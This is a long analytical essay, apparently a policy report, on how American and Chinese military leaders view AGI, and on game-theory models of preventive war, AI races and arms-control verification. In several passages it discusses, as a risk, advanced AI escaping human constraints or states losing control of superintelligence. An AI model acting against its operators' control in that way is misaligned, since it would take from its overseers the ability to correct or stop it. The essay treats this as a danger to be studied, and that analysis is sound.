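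An army that expected one AI system to be decisive would reserve its best people and computing power for it, guard it closely, and prepare for a rival finishing first. If it expected to win through many tools, it would instead buy software for thousands of units, train officers to use it, and count the users. An army could also do both, with a small secret team working on AGI while everyone else learns to use chatbots. Adoption programmes are therefore good evidence of what most of a force is doing, but weaker evidence of what its commanders ultimately expect.

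### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military theorists describe modernization in three stages. Mechanization gave armies engines and armour, informatization added networks and guided weapons, and intelligentization brings AI into command, weapons and decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) describes intelligentization as a top priority for Xi Jinping and integrating AI into operations as the key to it. The most ambitious goal of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is to match or surpass the American military by mid-century. That schedule is very slow for anyone who expects AGI within a few years, but Xi set it in 2017, before modern language models existed.

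The Five-Year Plan that China adopted in March 2026 prioritises the same transition. The plan's military goals emphasise AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and the networks that link them, according to Nishanth P in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised’ warfare*. An army would need all of these to fight with large numbers of drones and sensors, even if no one ever built AGI.

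The American and Israeli campaign against Iran made the subject more urgent. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. The commentary based this on AI systems that already existed.

### The article that names AGI

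On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on the effects of AGI on war. Both worked at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, a major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

An editor's note defines AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, and the text uses the English abbreviation throughout, so the usual doubt about the Chinese term for AGI does not arise here.

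Rong and Hu think AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, because it would speed up scientific and technological progress. They expect it to disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization did, and they raise the possibility that the weaker side in an unequal contest would have no chance to act. They write that many people expect only better weapons from AI, and think it might disappoint as cyberweapons did after the early excitement.

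Rong and Hu are much less sure that anyone could use AGI's power safely. AGI would deter an enemy most if it could fire weapons on its own authority, but then people would have handed decisions about life and death to a machine. If commanders kept that authority, AGI would lose much of its deterrent effect. Rong and Hu also cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, and that the PLA should first learn to work with AGI and guard against a surprise attack by an adversary that has it.

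Hu and Rong accept the conversion belief, that AGI turns into military power, and their point about scientific progress is close to the compounding belief. But they do not accept exclusion. They expect AGI to spread more easily than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they think the cheap equipment it makes possible will probably start a new arms race. They give no date for AGI. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang warns that people who believe they are 90% of the way to more general AI may later find they had barely covered 10%.

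The article is good evidence that a senior and well-regarded officer had thought about AGI as a strategic shock, but weak evidence of PLA policy, because it appeared on a page for debating military theory, in a column that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. The translator saw no follow-up in 2025 or 2026, when PLA writers turned to practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek's models and connecting sensors to command systems. Officers may have continued the discussion in classified papers or in journals that foreigners rarely see.

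### What PLA writers discussed in 2026

Several *PLA Daily* articles from the autumn of 2026 are about AI in war rather than AGI specifically. Their bylines don't include ranks, so it is hard to know how much authority the writers have.

Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, writing on 24 November about how armies will understand the battlefield, offer the clearest contrast with a single decisive system. They expect a shift from a "central brain" (中央大脑) to a "wise crowd" (智慧群体) of soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command posts. Each would observe, judge the situation and share its conclusions, so the force could keep working after an enemy knocked out a headquarters. People would make the qualitative judgements and leave the calculations to machines. Because the best plan keeps changing during a battle, commanders would stop searching for it and choose a good enough one from options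 ranked by software according to probability.

An army organised like this does not depend on one machine, but it could still want AGI, because a single very capable model can run on thousands of machines at once. The article is therefore better evidence of how the PLA wants to arrange its AI than of how capable it expects that AI to become.

The next day, Zhang Xicheng wrote that preparing for intelligentized war is like a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and that anyone who is "half a beat slow" (慢人半拍) will find it hard to catch up. This resembles the belief that a small lead compounds, but Zhang was writing about drones, intelligent sensing and quantum information. The problems he described were those of an army trying to absorb technology it already has. He thought that connecting a whole force mattered more than any single breakthrough, and that advanced equipment without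 shared data and trained people was only a collection of "technological ornaments" (科技摆件). He also complained that some units had received new equipment but were still planning operations out of old habit.

Li Shuwu discussed an even more practical subject, using simulations and databases to turn military theory into training. In November the PLA also began issuing a new official dictionary of military terms to replace the 2011 edition. *PLA Daily* highlighted "unmanned swarm saturation attack" (无人集群饱和攻击) and bionic robotics as new entries and did not mention AGI. But it named only a few entries, and more than 80% of the dictionary's content is new, so AGI may be in it.

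PLA writers' concerns about control are mostly that AI will be an unreliable tool. The Week (2025) describes a *PLA Daily* article from New Year's Eve 2024 that preferred that people make plans and AI carry them out, because AI lacks a commander's originality. A later article, which Liu covers in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, warned that models that agree with their users' mistakes could harm operations. Writers who expected AI to surpass every general would probably focus on other dangers.

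In a September 2026 article, Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that autonomous systems running out of control could escalate a conflict. But he wrote the article to promote the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing for foreign officials and scholars, and much of it praised China's proposals for governing AI. He was discussing autonomous weapons and decision systems, which could cause an accidental war without being generally intelligent.

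The PLA's purchases would be better evidence than articles, because they cost money. The best-known study, by Georgetown's CSET, examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. The PLA was buying many separate applications, including autonomous vehicles, software to analyse surveillance data, and systems to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Those contracts predate ChatGPT, and the PLA does not publish its most secret ones. The published contracts suggest that the PLA was spreading AI through the force in 2020, but they cannot show whether it has since started a project to build AGI.

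### The Pentagon's strategy

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed its current AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy orders the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven projects (Department of War, 2026).

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents to help run battles, from planning campaigns to striking targets |
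| Ender's Foundry | Build faster and better simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with pressure that changes as events do |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Automate office work |

None of the seven projects aims to build AGI, a term the strategy does not use. The strategy mentions special initiatives in classified annexes, which could include almost anything, but its public part relies on American companies to develop the models and on their investors to pay for most of the computing.

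Hegseth uses the language of an arms race, but his view of AI is the general-purpose-technology view. He calls military AI a race and writes that "speed wins", but he does not describe a finish line. He expects the race to continue "for the foreseeable future" and AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade. He wants to measure how quickly the department learns and adopts AI, which he calls the decisive variables.

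The strategy also requires suppliers to make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release. That would be a great improvement for an organisation that often works with old software, but someone who expected the next model to decide the contest with China would want the military to have it long before the public did.

The strategy bears on the control belief where Hegseth writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its makers intended. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites the sentence as evidence that the department puts speed ahead of safety. But Pentagon officials also use "alignment" for agreement between offices, and Hegseth may have meant that. If he meant AI alignment, he was probably thinking of systems whose mistakes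 the military could survive. The same judgment would be reckless for a machine more capable than its operators.

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI gives an advantage in "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, told a House subcommittee in May that the question had shifted from whether the technology worked to how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley 2026). The department has found this difficult, judging by Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), which counts Hegseth's plan for speeding up AI as the department's third in four years.

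In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue unchanged. The new name follows from Trump's order on terminology, so it is not evidence that the office expects superintelligence.

Hegseth and Stanley are both civilians. Serving American officers have said so little publicly about AGI that outsiders cannot tell whether the Joint Chiefs expect it soon, doubt it, or have not discussed it.

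### The committee that is supposed to study AGI

Congress tried to fill this gap in the defence act for fiscal 2026 by ordering the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Most of the services' second-ranking officers have seats, including the vice chiefs of staff of the Army and Air Force. According to the act's text in AGORA, the committee must write a policy for adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study how commanders could override such systems, and plan defences against an adversary that uses them.

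Senator Mike Rounds first proposed the committee in a July 2025 bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress dropped AGI from the name but kept it in the committee's duties, perhaps because a vaguer name was easier to agree on.

The law gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed or had met. The Pentagon does not have to announce either, so the committee may have been working in private. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet three or four times before its report is due in January 2027, and they worry that its members will delegate the work to subordinates.

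If the Pentagon's leaders believed that AGI was close and would be decisive, they would have strong reasons to get such a committee running quickly and to tell Congress, which controls their budget. The lack of any announcement is some evidence that AGI was not a high priority for the Pentagon in the first half of 2026, but only modest evidence, because large departments miss deadlines even on subjects they care about.

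Senator Jim Banks wanted the committee to examine the winner-take-all view. His office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces his 3 March letter to Hegseth, in which he asked whether AI that improves AI could give one side "an enduring AI lead", whether China's leaders were seeking such a lead, and how American intelligence would find out if they came close. He also asked how China views the opportunities and risks of AGI and superintelligence, and whether the Pentagon could detect secret data centres.

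Banks wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow and that the Pentagon should prepare for several possibilities. His questions suggest that he, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, took the compounding belief seriously without being committed to it. They also suggest that he had not received a satisfactory answer in classified briefings, although senators sometimes ask in public for information they already have.

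### The intelligence assessment

In their joint annual assessment of threats to the country, published in March 2026, American intelligence agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and say that global leadership in it gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The section on AI describes it helping armies choose targets, make decisions faster, design weapons, attack and defend computer networks, and run drones with less supervision, but does not mention AGI.

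The agencies say that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. As evidence of this effort, they cite China's drive for AI adoption at home and abroad, along with its talent, data and government funding. They do not say that China is trying to build AGI.

In the assessment's next section, on quantum computing, the agencies write that early developers will give their countries "an extraordinary technological advantage", partly because quantum computers could break current encryption. They make no comparable prediction about AI, though they could easily have done so if they had agreed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others.

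The omission of AGI from the public assessment is fair evidence that the agencies had not adopted the winner-take-all view as their common position by 14 March 2026, the cutoff for the information it used. But the assessment mainly covers threats in the coming year, so the agencies may have left out AGI simply because they expected it later. The cutoff also came before Mythos alarmed the government, and a classified version may say more.

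### Human control of weapons

The two governments have twice agreed in general terms that people should control military decisions. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. A few weeks earlier, General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, had said that AI should help with such decisions but never make them.

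The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and much less certain. It is known mainly from Scott Bessent's account on CNBC the day after the meeting, and no written statement released after the talks records it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said in that interview that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These commitments differ because the first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

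Even the stricter version allows a great deal of automation. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues explain that a commander can satisfy it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. In June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year as AI improves. If "involved" means the same in the Shenzhen understanding as in the directive, neither military would have to change much.

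Worry about automation is enough to explain both agreements. A simple program that launches missiles when radar indicates an attack could start a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor, and governments feared such accidents long before modern AI. Leaders also have a personal interest in the rule, since a machine that can order an attack takes away some of their power. Xi has particular reason to care because the Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces.

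The broader Shenzhen understanding could reflect a newer fear that advanced AI might act against its operators' wishes. The timing fits, since it came days after the *Qiushi* article about AI escaping human constraints and after Trump said he did not want AI to become too super. But Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and insisted in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead.

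Neither agreement would limit the uses of AGI that are supposed to make it decisive. A state could use AGI to design weapons, break into networks or find submarines while a human officer approved every attack. Leaders could therefore accept the rule without giving up anything they thought important, whether they held the winner-take-all view or regarded AGI as science fiction.

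## How beliefs about AGI can lead to war or to agreement

War destroys things that two governments could have divided, so both would usually have done better to settle. They may still fight if one of them expects to be much weaker later. Its rival can offer good terms today, but nothing obliges the rival to keep offering them once it is stronger. AGI could produce such a shift in power, and governments would have to act before knowing whether it would. Their beliefs about AGI could therefore cause a war even if AGI turned out to have little effect on the balance of power.

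### Why bargains fail

In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon set out the puzzle of why states fight when a peaceful division would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth 6, each would win a war with probability 0.5, and each would lose 1 by fighting. Each state's expected gain from war is 2, which is half of 6, or 3, minus the 1 lost by fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each state more than 2, such as 3 each, is better for both.

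Fearon's two main explanations for war are private information and the commitment problem. Governments know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they have reasons to exaggerate it, so they may disagree about what settlement would be fair. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI makes this worse because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could each enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

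A commitment problem arises when both sides agree on a fair division but the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this explains several apparently different kinds of war, and that the speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining one a little at a time. If it shifts quickly, the rising state may not have enough to offer today. The declining state may then start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be much weaker later.

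### A trailing state's decision

An example with invented numbers shows how strong a state's beliefs about AGI would have to be before it attacked. A trailing state and its rival are competing over stakes worth 1 today and 5 in the future. If they fight now, the trailing state has a 0.5 probability of winning everything and loses 1 in the fighting either way, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2.

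If the state keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most 1 today, the value of everything at stake today. What it gets later depends on how well it could do by threatening war then. Its chance of winning will be 0.45 if the rival's AGI turns out to be an ordinary advantage and 0.1 if it is decisive. The later bargain is therefore worth 5 times that chance, minus the 1 it would lose by fighting, and never less than zero because the state can always decline to fight. Its leaders are risk-neutral, so they value a 50% chance of 6 as much as a certain 3.

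| Chance that the rival's AGI is decisive | Expected chance of winning later | Most that peace can offer | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.415 | 2.08 | 2 |
| 14% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.345 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2 |

The trailing state fights once it believes the chance that AGI is decisive is above about 14%. If its rival would also lose 1 from war, the rival would get only 2 by fighting, so it would gladly promise an even split of the whole 6, which gives each side 3. But once the rival had a decisive AGI, it could take back the future part of that promise, and the trailing state could not stop it.

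A leader can think decisive AGI is unlikely and still put its probability well above 14%. A leader who is 80% sure of each of the six winner-take-all beliefs would put it at 26%, as calculated earlier. In this example, that leader would attack even while thinking that the fear behind the attack was probably mistaken.

The 14% threshold assumes that the two states will still be unsure about AGI when they bargain later. If they will know the truth by then, the trailing state will still have a useful threat should AGI prove ordinary, so waiting becomes more attractive. The threshold then rises to 20%, and the cost of war matters more.

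| Cost of war | Value of war now | Fights above this chance, if still unsure later | Fights above this chance, if the truth is known later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 14% | 33% |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 14% | 71% |
| 2 or more | 1 or less | Never | Never |

If war would do damage of 2 or more to the trailing state, that state never does better by fighting, however sure it is that AGI will be decisive, because it can get 1 today by accepting its rival's offer. Nuclear war would do far more damage than that. A limited strike might do less but could escalate. If the damage is 1 when the strike stays limited and 20 when it leads to nuclear war, a 5.3% chance of escalation brings the expected damage to 2.

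The conclusion also depends on the stakes. If the future were worth 3 or less instead of 5, the state would not fight even if it were certain that AGI would be decisive. A leader who expects to lose a decade of export markets therefore has much less reason to fight than one who expects permanent subjection.

The example treats each state as a single actor with known odds, has only two periods, and assumes that a war now would settle the future for good. A defeated rival might rebuild its laboratories in a few years, which would make attacking less worthwhile. The example also omits sabotage and espionage, which are less destructive than war. Real leaders are not risk-neutral, as the example assumes. Many would refuse an even gamble on national survival, while others take more risks when they think they are already losing. The 14% is therefore not an estimate for Beijing or Washington. The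 example does show that a modest probability of a very large loss can be enough to make a state attack if the expected losses from war look bearable.

### RAND's work on preventive attack

The American research organisation RAND has studied this danger for AGI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

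Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the later version in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. According to Clark (2025), the study has four variables: how power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. The example above includes the first three and assumes the fourth, since the stronger rival always takes whatever it can. A state that expected its rival to be restrained would have less reason to attack.

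RAND sets demanding conditions for an attack. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irrevocably, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force can prevent this without escalating into a general war that could destroy them anyway. Leaders who believed all of that "might roll the iron dice", according to the study. The risk is highest if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state has time to catch up.

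RAND's finding about monopolies means that the leading state may be at least as likely to attack as the trailing state. Suppose instead that the leading state already has AGI and would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but only 0.5 once its rival has AGI too. With the same stakes, it would fight if its losses from war were below 4.4, compared with 2 for the trailing state. The leading state would also have seen its own AGI work, while the trailing state has to act on a forecast.

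But a 0.9 chance of winning makes little sense against a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon, whose 1995 article helped explain preventive war, argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, he writes, wars between great powers resembled wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Now they resemble auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear destruction, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

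To escape this, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts it could do either. A disarming strike would rely on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The rival could add decoys or, if missile defences became very good, smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm them may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

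Fearon is persuasive about the obstacles that people can foresee, which apply to most of the proposed ways AGI could be decisive. But leaders act on what they expect. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

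A RAND exercise gives some evidence that beliefs about AGI change what people recommend. Participants responded to the same news of AGI, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is weak evidence of what a president would do, because people in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their advice.

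Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack. Clark's company has an interest in how governments regard powerful AI, but the dilemma follows from RAND's findings. Governments could reduce the danger without changing anyone's beliefs by making attacks less likely to succeed. The study suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single strike could stop a country's AGI programme.

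### Four combinations of belief

The outcome depends on which of the two states holds the winner-take-all view.

| | Trailing state holds the view | Trailing state does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading state holds the view** | Strong motives to attack, and to agree on limits | The leading state races, and the trailing state sees little reason for alarm |
| **Leading state does not** | The trailing state fears a bid for dominance that nobody is making | Commercial and military competition without a finish line |

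*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating when both states hold the winner-take-all view. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could steal the research, China would keep pace and the United States would gain little. If they could not, China would have more reason to attack.

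Katzke and Futerman identify only three situations in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or China might think it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself. They consider secrecy unrealistic because the project would require huge data centres and amounts of electricity. The last situation requires a race so close that either side could lose by slowing down for safety. But they may overstate the risk of war, since their argument also depends on China believing that it could strike American data centres without starting a nuclear war.

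If only the leading state believes AGI is strategically decisive, the trailing state has little motive to attack. Katzke and Futerman say that the leading state would have no reason to race either, because nobody would be racing against it. That follows if the leading state wants only security. A state that wanted dominance, or that expected its rival to adopt the same belief later, might race hardest while the rival was complacent. It would also struggle to hide its belief, because the rival could infer it from emergency spending, secrecy around laboratories or a total ban on chip sales.

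The reverse case has had much less attention, and may be the easiest to blunder into. The leading state regards its AI companies as ordinary businesses, while the trailing state sees them as the early stages of a bid to rule the world. Because the leading state sees no reason anyone would attack a data centre, it neither protects its data centres well nor tries to reassure the trailing state. In principle, the leading state should be willing to make a deal, since it would not be giving up anything it thought decisive. But to get the deal, the trailing state would have to explain its fear, which might convince the leading state that AGI was worth racing for.

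The trailing state's fear also depends on how far behind it expects to be. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses "near-totally disempowered" to mean that the Chinese Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. It points out that an American lead of one week would not automatically cause either outcome. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably keep its position. Chinese leaders could therefore expect superintelligence soon without expecting China to be near-totally disempowered.

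When neither state holds the winner-take-all view, a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, though the two could still fight over Taiwan or something else. In late 2026, the statements and actions of American and Chinese leaders fit this case better than any other, with some hedging on both sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Leaders' beliefs could also change suddenly. According to the paper, an attack would be most likely if a rival's best systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

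### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Short of war, each state has to decide whether to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government could choose to race despite a terrible risk. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it and ending human life. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build it, with results Americans would consider just as bad. The United States would then build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision.

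People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The two games can differ in a single number. The table shows one state's payoffs. The trust dilemma numbers are Katzke and Futerman's, and the 12 is invented. Their table fits their argument only if the first number in each pair is the column player's payoff, so the pairs are read that way here.

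| Game | This state's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | Race | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 12 | 1 |

The disagreement is over what a state gains by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman put that gain at only 2 because the winner could provoke a war, lose control of its AGI, or give a small group at home the power to overthrow the government. Someone confident of avoiding all three would put it above 10 and see a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the two countries are playing therefore depends heavily on whether their leaders believe they can control AGI.

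*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), derives a condition that separates the two games. A is the value of reaching AGI first, and B is the value of reaching it second. If one country hurries and the other is careful, the careful one comes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either country hurries, both suffer an expected loss of c from accidents, misuse or conflict. Hurrying against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both countries can safely be careful as long as each expects the other to be.

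Beliefs about AGI affect the decision to hurry by changing how much worse leaders think second place is than first. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10. Leaders who hold the general-purpose-technology view might value second place at 80, because they expect to adopt whatever the rival invents. Their gain from hurrying is 0.2 × 20 = 4, well below the danger of 10. Leaders who hold the winner-take-all view might value second place at 5. Their gain is 0.2 × 95 = 19, so they hurry even though they fear an accident just as much.

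How soon leaders expect AGI also matters. Abraham and colleagues extend the model to repeated rounds, in which the countries earn ordinary returns from AI and AGI may arrive. Suppose that careful development earns a country 2 more per round than hurrying while the other country is careful, perhaps because hurried laboratories neglect useful products. Even the leaders who value second place at 5 will then stay careful if they think the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 18%. This is mildly reassuring, because the belief that AGI is near has the least support in public statements from both capitals. It would be less reassuring if leaders concluded from the advances of 2026 that AGI was close.

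### How a false belief can start a race

In a trust dilemma, each state's choice depends on its second-order beliefs, or what it thinks the other side believes and will therefore do. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This low threshold depends on their giving 0 to a state that is left behind and 1 to a state in a mutual race. That difference is small for anyone who assumes that superintelligence would put the loser at the winner's mercy. If being left behind is worth −20 instead, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 72% chance that its rival will.

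Suppose two states both have the harsher payoffs and are both holding back, and each is 90% confident that the other is doing so. One state's intelligence agency then mistakes a rival company's new commercial data centre for a secret AGI project. Its government's confidence falls to 60%, so it starts racing. The other government sees a real crash programme and starts one too. The agency soon finds plenty of evidence of a race, but its own mistake caused that race.

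In a trust dilemma, two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted, and an analyst looking at it later would struggle to work out how it began. The same spending could come from a government that wanted to dominate its rival or from one that feared being dominated. Racing is therefore evidence that a government expects its rival to race, and weaker evidence that it wanted to race itself. American analysts who overestimated the Soviet missile force during the "missile gap" might have helped cause such a race even if Soviet leaders had been content with the few missiles they had.

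A government can also be drawn into a race or a conflict without believing that AGI will be decisive. If Beijing believes that Washington expects AGI to bring lasting dominance, it may worry that American leaders will take greater risks over Taiwan once they think they have it, whether or not the technology would justify their confidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that American talk of a race could push China into one it has not so far joined. Chinese officials have heard such talk for years without obviously starting to race, so talk alone seems unlikely to have that effect, though it might if combined with an American crash programme.

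How long the uncertainty lasts may also matter. In the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states must guess at each other's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competitors already cut corners on safety and that moving faster would make the consequences worse. In the example of the mistaken agency, openness would clearly help, but speed would leave the government less time to discover the mistake.

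### The shared danger

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the fullest recent case that both countries have an interest in avoiding a race. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but in this one the winner could end up as badly off as the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already made a related argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so the two papers are not independent support for each other. The earlier paper also warns that belief in a decisive advantage gives states an incentive for preventive war.

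The danger of losing control is a reason for restraint only if holding back would reduce that danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which holding back does not reduce it. Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size does not affect either side's decision to deploy its system or wait. The paper calls this the "cancellation effect". In the model's "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect a net loss, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

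The same cancellation occurs in the model by Abraham and colleagues when a country expects its rival to rush. The loss c then appears on both sides of the country's calculation, so only the prize affects its decision. Fear of a shared catastrophe can therefore restrain two states only while they trust each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. The models differ mainly in whether one state's restraint can still prevent the disaster. It probably can when only two countries are near the frontier, but each additional country able to build AGI makes this less likely.

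### Whether anyone could verify restraint

The strongest practical objection to an agreement is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping it. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without seeing so much that they learn military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the rest of the economy does not use it widely. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

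Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military AI recognisable. Such a cartel could help with weapons, but it would do little about a company that trained an AGI for commercial reasons.

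Current industry practice supports the pessimists. Companies train frontier models as commercial products, often in data centres that also serve customers, where inspectors would struggle to tell permitted computing from prohibited computing. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Limits on large data centres might therefore delay a race by some years without preventing one permanently.

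Imperfect verification can still be enough, however. Suppose a state needs to be 72% confident of its rival's restraint and currently puts the chance of cheating at 40%. If inspections would catch 70% of cheating and never raise false alarms, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the chance of cheating to about 17%, and the state holds back. If they would catch only 20%, the chance falls only to about 35%, and the state races. No country has tried inspecting AI laboratories, so it is unknown whether inspections would catch closer to 70% or 20% of cheating.

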